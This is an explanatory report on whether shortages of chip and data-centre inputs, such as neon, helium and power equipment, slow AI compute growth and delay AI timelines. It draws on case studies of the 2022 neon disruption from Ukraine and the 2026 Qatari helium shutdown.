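# Do shortages of helium, neon, transformers, gas turbines, enriched fuel and water predict AI timelines?

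## How a shortage of a physical input could slow AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn and run on specialized chips in data centers, both of which depend on physical supplies. Chip factories use rare gases such as neon and helium, and large volumes of very pure water. Data centers need electricity, which requires turbines to generate it, transformers to deliver it and, in some plans, enriched uranium to fuel new reactors. Many also need cooling water. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of capability, and they usually assume some rate of growth in computing power. If a shortage of one of these supplies could keep growth below that rate, news of the shortage would be a reason to push the forecast dates back.

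### From input to capability

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI capability as the output of several layers of inputs. Training a model requires data, algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute requires chips, an AI chip requires logic, memory and packaging (the step that joins the other two into a working part), and all of this runs on electricity.

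Chip factories use neon, helium and pure water, so a shortage of any of them reduces the number of chips made. Data centers depend on turbines, transformers and reactor fuel for power and on water for cooling, so a shortage of these leaves some chips with nowhere to run. Total compute is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or the data center capacity to run them.

The last step, from compute to capability, needs a measure of capability. A common one is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. The product A × C is effective compute. Algorithms improve in their model according to

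dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. A compute shortage therefore does damage twice, directly through a smaller C and then through fewer experiments. The equation leaves out research labor, which is a contestable choice, as the three concede. If researchers, human or AI, could keep improving algorithms without more experiments, a shortage would cost less than the model implies.

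### Binding constraints and early warnings

A binding constraint is an input whose shortage reduces output, so that a little more of it would yield more output. An input can be scarce and expensive without being a binding constraint. For example, extra neon lets a chipmaker that has run out of it make more chips, but doesn't help one that is waiting for memory.

Economists face the same problem when they study why a country is not growing. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani (2021) give four signs that an input is a binding constraint. The input's price is high, or would be if it traded freely. Output rises when more of the input arrives. Users try to get around the shortage. Businesses that need little of the input do better than businesses that need a lot. Attempts to get around a shortage are probably the hardest sign to interpret for AI, because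 they show real scarcity, but output never falls if they succeed. Santos and Hani add that an input binds only when it is scarcer than the other inputs it is used with.

For any shortage, we need to find out whether the amount of AI compute fell below what it would otherwise have been, whether the scarce input was the cause, and whether the warning came early enough to be useful.

The comparison with "what it would have been" matters because the total grows so quickly that it can keep rising even when a shortage slows it. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI's inputs, put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would still more than double if a shortage removed a sixth of the compute due at the end of the year.

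The cause of a slowdown is harder to establish, because several inputs tend to be scarce at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions shortages that delay important chip components, and in 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit training before chip manufacturing did. If memory, packaging and a gas all run short in the same quarter and chip output is lower than expected, the gas shortage is to blame only if more gas would have raised output.

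The warning has to work as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the thing being forecast and predicts its change. The OECD publishes composite leading indicators for the business cycle and aims for a lead of six to nine months. Even these predict the direction of a turn but not its size. *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of course slides from the University at Albany, adds further criteria, including a consistent lead, prompt data and few false signals. If warnings of a helium shortage appear every few years and compute growth stays on trend each time, the next warning carries little information, even if the shortage is real.

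A drop in chip production would give some warning before it slowed AI, because new chips are not put to use immediately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. Production lost in January would therefore reduce working compute some time between April and July, and affect the models trained on it later still. That is enough notice for a forecaster to revise a date, but not for a chip company to build a new factory, which takes three to five years according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

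### Reading prices and quantities together

A higher price alone doesn't show that supply has shrunk, because growing demand also raises prices. The quantity sold distinguishes the two cases, since it rises when demand grows and falls when supply shrinks. The St. Louis Fed's *Supply, Demand and the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge* (2025) applies this rule to each category of American consumer prices. It attributes about two-thirds of the above-trend rise in prices in 2021 and 2022 to demand, although supply problems dominated in some categories, such as cars. The method comes from the economist Adam Shapiro, whose San Francisco Fed paper *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* compares unexpected changes in price and quantity. This suits AI well because nearly every quantity in the field rises each year, so only the difference from the expected path is informative.

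The market for rented AI chips illustrates this rule. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. The world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Since price and quantity rose together, growing demand was the main cause of the price increase. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) similarly reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Customers reasonably experience this as a shortage, even though the stock of chips has not shrunk.

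When supply and demand shift in the same month, the rule labels only the larger shift, which can hide the smaller one. The label also does not identify the event behind the change, as the St. Louis Fed economists point out. Gases and chips are separate markets, so a gas may show a loss of supply, with its price up and quantity down, while chip output is unaffected.

Sometimes the price doesn't reveal a shortage. Suppliers of scarce gases may ration their contract customers, a practice called allocation, instead of raising the contract price. Manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment may keep their prices the same and quote a longer lead time, the wait between order and delivery. Santos and Hani suggest estimating a "shadow price" in such cases, meaning what buyers would pay if they could. For turbines and transformers, the lead time itself often serves as a rough substitute. Like a price,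 it needs careful interpretation, since a longer wait can come from more orders as easily as from fewer deliveries.

### Four buffers

Between a shortage of an input and a loss of output stand four buffers: stocks, outbidding other users, substitution and recycling.

In a shortage, buyers can draw on stocks immediately, until they run out, and richer buyers can outbid other users for as long as those users have supply left to take. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), described the uses of a raw material as rivals for one supply, and AI's position among those rivals varies greatly by input. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. They could still outbid phone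 and laptop makers for logic chips, but there were hardly any other buyers left to outbid for packaging.

Substitution includes both using a different material and using less of the same one. In Marshall's example, if plasterers become expensive, builders can hire someone outside the trade, or people can have less plaster in their houses. Recycling lets a factory buy less of a material while still using the same amount. If it captures and cleans half of the gas it uses, it needs to buy only half as much.

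Outbidding is easy when the input accounts for very little of the product's cost. Marshall used the plasterers to explain this too: their wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that even a 50% raise would hardly change its price. He listed three other conditions under which a cut in supply makes an input's price soar. The input has no good substitute, buyers badly want the final product, and the other inputs become cheaper when production slows. The small cost share turns out to need a qualification, which John Hicks supplied and Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains. In the simplest case, where the other inputs are available at fixed prices, a 1% rise in the input's price reduces purchases of it by

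θη + (1 − θ)σ percent

where θ is the input's share of cost, η is the percentage drop in sales when the product's price rises by 1%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. As θ approaches zero, only σ is left. A tiny cost share therefore makes buyers insensitive to price only if the input is hard to replace. For a gas with no ready substitute, σ is near zero too, and chipmakers will buy it at almost any price.

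So a large jump in the price of such a gas is weak evidence of harm to AI. Akimitsu reaches the same conclusion about gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, and argues that the danger is chipmakers being unable to get it at all. The argument does not extend to power. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so higher prices for power equipment would noticeably raise the total cost.

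A hypothetical example shows how the buffers work. Chip factories use 20 of every 100 units of a gas, which makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A fire destroys a plant that made 30 of the 100 units, and the price triples, adding 0.2% to the cost of a chip. The factories pay the higher price, other users get 30 fewer units, and chip output does not change. If the factories had instead used 90 of the 100 units, the remaining 70 would leave them at least 20 short at any price. Without stocks or substitutes, chip output would fall by at least 22%. But if the factories could recapture and reuse 30% of their gas, they would need only 63 new units, and the remaining 70 would be enough.

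### Total compute and frontier training

A fall in the world's AI compute would not necessarily slow frontier training, meaning the final training runs of the most capable models and the experiments that prepare for them. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers of such models with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. A developer can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it, which it cannot do indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing that much faster than the total hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, a shortage that slowed growth in the total would slow them too.

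A developer can also shift compute from one use to another. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end its video app, Sora, which had been using a significant amount of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Scarcity was only part of the reason, because the company was also narrowing its focus under pressure from competitors, but Axios described all the frontier companies as short of processing power. These shifts can be large for a short period. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI supposed that a company could put as much as 80% of its capacity into training when it starts a big training run.

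In a compute shortage, the final training run is the easiest part of a model's development to protect, because it uses a small share of the compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. A company short of compute could therefore cut experiments and still release its next model on time. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments are the source of better algorithms, those cuts would slow progress a model or two later.

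### A one-time loss and a slower growth rate

For a forecast, how long a shortage lasts matters more than how severe it gets. Suppose the buffers for the invented gas fail for a few months, and world AI compute rises from 100 units to 220 over the year instead of 260. The plant then reopens, and growth resumes at 2.6-fold a year. Compute stays about two months behind its old path, so milestones due in one year and in ten years both slip by about two months. The delay shrinks if the chip factories later make up the lost production.

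If the gas instead stays scarce permanently and compute growth settles at a doubling each year, the level of compute due in one year would arrive four to five months late. The level due in five years would arrive almost two years late, and the level due in ten years almost four years late.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, likewise notes that long-range forecasts of capability are far more sensitive to a change in the doubling rate than to a constant factor. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of a developer's research compute, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. They measure growth on a logarithmic scale, where a drop in compute growth from 2.6-fold to twofold is a 27% cut. The time horizon would then grow 27% more slowly.

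A fire or a blockade usually causes a one-time loss, because it removes a fixed amount of supply and then ends. A lasting fall in the growth rate requires a supply constraint that persists for years, such as equipment makers that cannot or will not expand as fast as demand from data centers grows.

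## Neon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shut down plants that had supplied roughly a third to a half of the neon used to make chips. Because demand for chips didn't cause the shutdown, it is a good test of whether losing a rare gas reduces chip output.

### What neon does and where it comes from

Chip factories print circuits by lithography, which means shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. They repeat the step for each layer of the chip. Most layers need deep-ultraviolet light, which comes from gas-filled lasers. Argon or krypton combines with fluorine to produce the light, but neon makes up 96% to 97.5% of the gas, according to *Noble gases and the shock of war*, from the optics society SPIE. Factories have to change the gas regularly. Helium can't replace neon because the lasers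 perform much worse with it, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)*, a 2022 briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, make light by firing a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of tin, so they don't use neon as their laser gas. AI chips still need neon because the same factories print the remaining layers with deep-ultraviolet light. Chiao (2022), in *Ukrainian-Russian Conflict Affects Semiconductor Gas Supply*, estimated that process generations that rely mainly on deep-ultraviolet light made up about 75% of contract chipmakers' capacity and over 90% of capacity for DRAM, the type of memory that AI chips use.

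Neon makes up 0.0018% of air. Producers capture it by cooling air until the gases condense one by one, which is profitable only at the largest air separation plants. Most of these are next to steel mills, because steelmaking uses a lot of oxygen. The crude product is about half neon, and a second plant purifies it to more than 99.999%. The JRC counted fewer than 20 of these purification plants worldwide. Chipmakers must test gas from any new source, which takes 3 to 18 months according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a US International Trade Commission briefing.

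Ukraine's large role in neon supply dates from the Soviet Union, which equipped its big steel mills to capture rare gases for experimental laser weapons, missiles and satellites. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Ukraine kept its old mills running, while newer mills elsewhere left out the gas-capture equipment.

### The size of the loss

The Ukrainian companies Ingas and Cryoin purified most of the country's neon. Cryoin, in Odesa, shut down on February 24, the day the invasion began. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russian forces besieged. Alper (2022) confirmed on March 11, in *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips*, that both had stopped operating. Her news agency, Reuters, calculated that they had supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon.

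Reuters used the companies' production figures and an estimate by the market research firm Techcet that chipmakers consumed about 540 metric tons of neon in 2021, or roughly 50,000 cubic meters a month. Ingas made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic meters a month and sold about 75% of it to the chip industry. Cryoin made 10,000 to 15,000. Ingas's sales to the chip industry and Cryoin's output add up to 21,000 to 30,000 cubic meters a month, around half of what chipmakers consumed.

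Ukraine's customs data suggest a smaller loss. *A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* (DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker, 2022) puts the country's 2021 exports at about 203,000 cubic meters, including some krypton and xenon. Even if all of that had been chip-grade neon, it would come to about 17,000 cubic meters a month, roughly a third of what chipmakers used.

Other estimates of Ukraine's share range from 40% to 70%, partly because they measure different things. Ukrainian plants also purified crude neon from Russian steel mills, so Ukraine had a much larger share of the purified gas than of the crude.

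### Prices in 2014 and 2022

Neon was already expensive before the invasion because China had closed steel mills to reduce pollution ahead of the Winter Olympics. The Chinese price of industrial-grade neon then rose from 1,850 yuan per cubic meter on February 24 to 16,000 about three weeks later, according to Che's *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making*.

South Korean customs data cover a longer period. The prices below come from *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* (Hwang, 2024) and two trade publications, ETNews and Abachy. Hwang gives the unit as liters, but the numbers match the customs data only if the unit is kilograms.

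| Period | Korean import price per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 average | $58 | Hwang |
| January 2022 | $122 | Abachy |
| April 2022, gas from China | $1,460 | ETNews |
| June 2022, gas from China | $2,900 | ETNews |
| 2022 average | $1,612 | Hwang |
| 2023 average | $163 | Calculated from Hwang |

Chipmakers paid less than this, since most buy neon on long contracts. ETNews found that gas suppliers were still charging them the first-quarter price in the summer of 2022. Wu (2023), in *TSMC says it's working hard to control costs*, reported that the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in May 2023 that the company had paid up to six or seven times the normal price.

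Even at the import price, neon cost very little compared with the value of the chips. If chipmakers everywhere had paid the 2022 Korean average for all 540 tons, they would have spent about $870 million, or 0.16% of the $556 billion of chips sold in 2021. Neon also has no ready substitute, so it is close to the case Hicks described.

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had caused a similar price spike. Ukraine's rare gas exports fell 35% between 2014 and 2015, and their average price rose from $51 to $174 per cubic meter. By 2017 the price had fallen to $67. DeCarlo and Goodman cite reports of a sharper jump, of over 600%, right after the annexation.

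DeCarlo and colleagues used data from the earlier shock to forecast how the invasion would affect neon prices. They assumed that chipmakers would buy the same amount of neon at any price, and estimated from the 2015 data that a 1% rise in price increased supply from other countries by about 0.5%. Ukraine's share of the market had fallen from 70% to 50% by 2021, so the same percentage cut in its exports would raise prices less than before. The model predicted that prices would rise 84% in 2022 if Ukrainian exports fell by 35%, and 195% if they fell by 70%. By the same formula, prices would roughly quadruple if exports stopped completely.

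Actual prices went well past that. TSMC paid up to seven times the normal price, and Korean importers paid about 28 times the 2021 average. Panic buying probably caused some of the excess. The Korean news site TheElec reported that customers were buying in bulk to build up their stocks.

### Whether factories cut production

None of the large chipmakers reported cutting production for lack of neon. Around the time of the invasion, Intel, SK Hynix and GlobalFoundries said they expected little or no disruption (Silicon UK, *Chip Makers Ease Disruption Concerns After Russian Invasion*). These statements are weak evidence, because companies like to reassure investors and nobody's neon stocks had run out yet. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), from late March, are more useful. The American memory maker expected higher costs but no loss of near-term production. TSMC's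 chief executive was still describing neon as a cost problem more than a year after the stoppage.

The output data are consistent with this. Worldwide shipments of silicon wafers reached a record 3,679 million square inches in the first quarter of 2022 (SEMI, *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Edge Higher to New Record*, 2022) and another record of 3,741 million in the third (SEMI, *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Set New Record in Q3 2022*, 2022). These are blank wafers shipped to chip factories, and some may have gone into storage. But TSMC also reported that its revenue rose 33.5% in 2022.

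The official trade analysis doesn't show whether chipmakers got enough neon. DeCarlo and Goodman expected in April 2022 that the conflict would affect chip supply, but the July model assumes that chipmakers get all the neon they need and forecasts only prices.

The one contrary claim comes from Opportimes' *Semiconductor shortages due to neon gas and Ukraine* (2022), which cites a US Federal Reserve report as finding that the invasion had made the global chip shortage worse. As evidence, it describes a jump in the prices of neon, palladium and other materials in the first days of the war, which does not establish that anyone made fewer chips. The lack of information about small chipmakers is a bigger gap in the evidence. Techcet's president warned at the time that many of them lacked the stocks and buying power of Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and they publish much less about their operations.

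The chip shortage had begun in 2020, when the pandemic raised demand for electronics. The scarcest parts included power-management chips, Wi-Fi chips and microcontrollers. Chiao lists these among the products that depend on deep-ultraviolet lithography, so a serious neon shortage should have made them harder to get. But Micron said in March 2022 that shortages of non-memory chips were easing, although it expected some to last into 2023.

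### What replaced Ukrainian neon

Some of the adjustment came before the war. After the 2015 price spike, the makers of deep-ultraviolet lasers changed their software and began recycling gas inside the system. The JRC estimates that this cut the lasers' neon use by 25% to 70%. In 2016 the industrial gas company Linde invested $250 million in a Texas plant designed to produce 40,000 cubic meters a year, according to SPIE, but DeCarlo and Goodman could not establish what had become of it. Asia Business Daily's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'* reported that Korean chipmakers credited their calm in 2022 to lessons from the Crimean episode.

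When the Ukrainian plants stopped, neon stocks covered the first months. Estimates of these stocks range from one to twelve months' use, and ETNews put the usual Korean stock at more than three months. A factory that lost half its supply could make a three-month stock last six months, until about the end of August 2022.

Chinese neon began to fill the gap in the spring, after the Olympic restrictions on Chinese steel mills happened to end in March. Korea bought a record 17.1 tons from China in May, despite the high price. Korea needed only about 10 tons a month by the JRC's figures, so its importers were probably adding to their stocks at the peak of the crisis. China's share of Korean imports rose from 60% in 2021 to between 80% and 100% in 2022. The only global figure is a forecast by a Chinese gas company manager, whom Che interviewed, that China's share of supply might rise from 30% to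 50%. If that happened and total use stayed the same, China alone replaced at least two-fifths of the loss.

New Korean production was much smaller. The steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC started producing neon at POSCO's Gwangyang steelworks in 2022, in a project they had planned before the invasion. Its capacity of 22,000 cubic meters a year could meet 16% of Korean demand, but less than 4% of chipmakers' worldwide use. Korean production mattered more to individual buyers such as SK Hynix, which got about 40% of its neon from Korean suppliers in 2022 and planned to reach 100% by 2024, according to *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*. TSMC's plan for neon production in Taiwan had a target of three to five years, which was too slow to help.

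Large-scale recycling also arrived too late for the 2022 shock. Hwang reported in March 2024 that Samsung had made chips with recycled neon without loss of quality, and would use it for 75% of its lithography needs from 2025. Samsung collects the gas from its lasers and a partner company purifies it. If the plan has worked, Samsung now needs to buy only a quarter as much new neon and would be far less vulnerable to a second stoppage.

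### Whether falling chip demand hid the damage

A slump in chip demand may explain why factories avoided a neon shortage in the second half of 2022, but it can't explain why they avoided one in the first few months after the invasion. Micron earned record revenue in the quarter that ended in early June 2022. It didn't forecast a fall until the end of that month, when it blamed weak sales of PCs and phones, customers' excess inventories and lockdowns in China, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*.

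The autumn is harder to judge. Reuters' *Micron says near-term output safe from Ukraine supply hit, costs to rise*, published in March 2022, included a warning that the shortfall would take seven to nine months to appear. By then memory makers were in a slump, and their lower output could have hidden a neon shortage. But TSMC was still growing, with October revenue 56% higher than a year earlier, according to Shilov's *TSMC to Build Neon Supply Chain After Russia Decimated Global Supply*. Higher prices can explain some of that increase, but TSMC could hardly have achieved it if its lasers had been short of neon.

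The slump was also too small to offset the missing supply on its own. Semiconductor Digest reported that the market for electronic gases shrank by nearly 12% in 2023. If neon use fell by the same proportion, lower demand offset between a quarter and a little over a third of the missing supply.

The slump probably had a larger effect on the price. In early 2023 Korea's monthly neon imports fell to 2.4 tons, the lowest in eight years, while the import price dropped to about $54 per kilogram. Falling imports at falling prices suggest weaker demand, although new domestic production and full stocks also reduced the need for imports. The slump made the recovery look quicker and cheaper than it would have been in a boom.

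### Neon supply in 2025 and 2026

Neon no longer appears to be scarce. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, attributes the rise in semiconductor material prices in summer 2026 to strong demand, the conflict in the Middle East and Chinese export controls. She singles out several materials, including silicon wafers, tungsten hexafluoride and helium (which had its own supply crisis that year), but not neon.

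However, the new suppliers have not yet had to support record chip production. Wafer shipments in the third quarter of 2025 were 3,313 million square inches, 11% below the 2022 peak, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 3% Year-on-Year in Q3 2025* (2025). The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so it can grow very fast without a matching rise in the number of wafers that need neon.

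The main remaining risk is that China, which replaced much of the lost Ukrainian supply, stops exporting neon. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reports that a temporary Chinese export ban helped make the United States the leading source of helium and other noble gases for all three. International trade codes combine neon with helium, so this change may be weak evidence about neon. If China stopped exporting neon, chipmakers would have to rely on stocks, recycling and smaller producers elsewhere.

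## Helium after the 2026 shutdown in Qatar

The world lost about a third of its helium supply in March 2026, when Iran attacked Qatar's gas plants and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This shortage is a harder test for chipmakers than the loss of Ukrainian neon was, because demand for AI chips kept booming through 2026, whereas chip demand slumped within months of the invasion of Ukraine. Qatar's helium shipments were also still far below normal in October. Even so, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan got through at least the first five months without broad disruption.

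### What chip factories use helium for

The best-known use is cooling silicon wafers. Etching machines heat a wafer as they remove material from it to form transistors, and the near-vacuum inside the machines leaves hardly any air to carry the heat away. Factories blow helium over the back of the wafer to keep its temperature constant, according to *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026). Helium is suitable because it conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing.

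Helium also carries chemical vapors to the wafer, where they form thin films, and flushes leftover gases out of the machines between steps. Technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers because its small atoms pass through cracks that block other gases. According to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimated that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium.

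### Why helium is hard to store

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock traps as natural gas. It usually makes up less than 0.5% of the gas, so separating it is profitable only at a very large scale, as Shah explains in *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*. Plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG) are well suited to this because they already chill the gas until the methane turns liquid, which leaves the helium behind. But helium output at these plants stops whenever LNG output does, whatever the price of helium.

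Producers ship helium overseas as a liquid at -269°C, in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each. A container keeps the helium cold for 35 to 48 days. After that the liquid boils, and safety valves release the gas into the air. A normal voyage takes about a month. In the spring of 2026, shipping lines avoided the war by sending vessels around southern Africa, which added 10 to 14 days and left almost no margin.

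The time limit applies to liquid helium in containers. Helium gas keeps much longer underground, and the French company Air Liquide has a storage cavern in Europe. The United States once had a federal reserve that could release helium in a shortage, but it completed its sale to the German gas company Messer in 2024. Shah argues that Messer will use the reserve to serve its own contracts.

### From the first strike to December

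Sources give different dates for the first strike because Iran attacked Qatar's gas plants more than once. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. On March 2, Iranian drones hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar processes its gas, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped making LNG and its by-products the same day, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). On March 4, QatarEnergy declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting its contracts, according to MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers*.

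The lasting damage came from missiles on March 18 and 19, which hit two of Qatar's 14 LNG production lines and part of Pearl, a plant that turns natural gas into liquid products. QatarEnergy expected the LNG repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). Some later accounts merge the attacks. For example, *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) dates the lasting damage to March 2.

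QatarEnergy put the lasting loss from the missile damage at about 310 million cubic feet (9 million cubic meters) of helium a year, or 14% of the country's helium exports, according to LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026). Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. The damage therefore removed less than 5% of world supply, and the rest of the loss came from the shutdown and the closed strait. This fits the view of Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, who said in October that the shortage would probably end if the strait opened (Marketplace, *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026).

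Qatar tried to resume exports in the summer. By mid-June, QatarEnergy was ready to restart Ras Laffan and needed about a month to reach its remaining capacity, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*. On July 7, an attack hit one of its LNG tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The next Qatari LNG cargo got through on about July 30, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026).

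Ship-tracking data for August showed no Qatari LNG tankers in the strait, although some may have crossed with their transponders off, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026). Traffic recovered in September to its highest level in more than two months (gCaptain, *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites*, 2026). LNG traffic is a useful sign of helium supply, even though these tankers don't carry helium, because a plant that cannot ship its LNG soon has to stop, which also stops its helium production. In October, 凤凰网 reported that helium production had partly resumed but shipping was still far below its prewar level.

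On December 5 QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said the damaged LNG lines should return between the middle and the end of 2029. He expected Pearl to restart within weeks (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). S&P Global had attributed the lasting helium loss to Pearl, so some of that helium may return much sooner than the LNG. QatarEnergy is extending its other force majeure declarations periodically, depending on conditions in the strait.

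Russia and China also restricted helium exports. Russia imposed controls in April that run to the end of 2027, to protect its military fiber-optic networks and drone production. Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy plants also reduced supply, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026). China temporarily banned exports on July 10, which *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interpreted as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

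### Prices from March to October

Kornbluth estimated that helium's spot price roughly doubled within about two weeks, though another analyst put the early rise at 50%. In China, prices rose 22.2% in just over a week, according to Mysteel's *China helium prices surge as Qatar outage disrupts supply* (2026). By mid-October the spot price had tripled, and helium traded at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, still below the peaks of more than $2,000 in earlier shortages.

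Spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, so spot prices are a poor guide to what chipmakers pay. Contract prices rose less. The Japanese gas company Nippon Sanso announced that it would raise prices for all its helium products in Japan by over 30% from July, according to *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026). In March, Aleksandr Romanenko of the market research firm IndexBox had forecast that an outage of 60 to 90 days would raise delivered prices by 25% to 50%, which was about right.

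Even a tripling of helium's price would barely affect the cost of making advanced chips. Shah estimates that helium makes up roughly 0.03% of the cost of a wafer made with extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so tripling its price would add about 0.06%. As with neon, the price reflects how badly other buyers wanted the gas and is a poor guide to chip output.

### The warnings and what happened

In late March, *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (Baptista, 2026) reported that tight helium supply had started to affect some production in technology supply chains, according to VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking equipment. A consultant in the same story warned that chipmakers might slow or stop production, but no chipmaker in the story said it had done so.

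Forecasters disagreed about how badly the shutdown would disrupt chipmaking. In April, Oxford Economics (*Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, 2026) expected no severe disruption, because chipmakers had reserves and recycling and could outbid other industries. In June, Kara wrote that East Asian chip factories had nearly used up their emergency stocks of 60 to 90 days. She expected delivery times for lower-priority consumer chips to exceed a year in the third quarter, and considered a shortage of finished AI chips likely within 3 to 12 months.

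As of July 31, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026), which Digitimes published the same day, warned of the danger to advanced chips. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor at Washington University in St. Louis, said she hadn't heard of any companies shutting their plants, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

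Wang's article is the best evidence here. Hayes doesn't work in the chip industry, and a factory can lose output without closing. The chipmakers' reassurances are even weaker evidence because they date from March, when nobody had run out of helium. TSMC said then that it did not "anticipate any significant impact at this time", and SK Hynix said there was almost no chance of an effect.

By a rough calculation, new supplies must have reached Taiwan by the end of July if Kara was right about the stocks. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The last prewar shipments would have arrived around the beginning of April. A factory that then lost 88% of its helium supply would run out of a 60-to-90-day stock between early June and mid-July,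 but Wang found no broad disruption at the end of July.

The share is uncertain because the 88% covers rare gases in general. Barclays estimated that Taiwan bought 69% of its helium from Gulf countries in 2024, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy declares force majeure on long term LNG contracts*. At that share, the stocks would have run out between late June and early August.

South Korea's position is less clear. It bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar, and Shah cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began 2026 with about six months of stock. Because the shutdown cut off only that 65%, the stock could last more than nine months, until January 2027. But Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada told Krugel that big Asian chipmakers tend not to keep much helium in reserve. If the six-month figure is right, Korean memory production may not yet have faced the full shortage.

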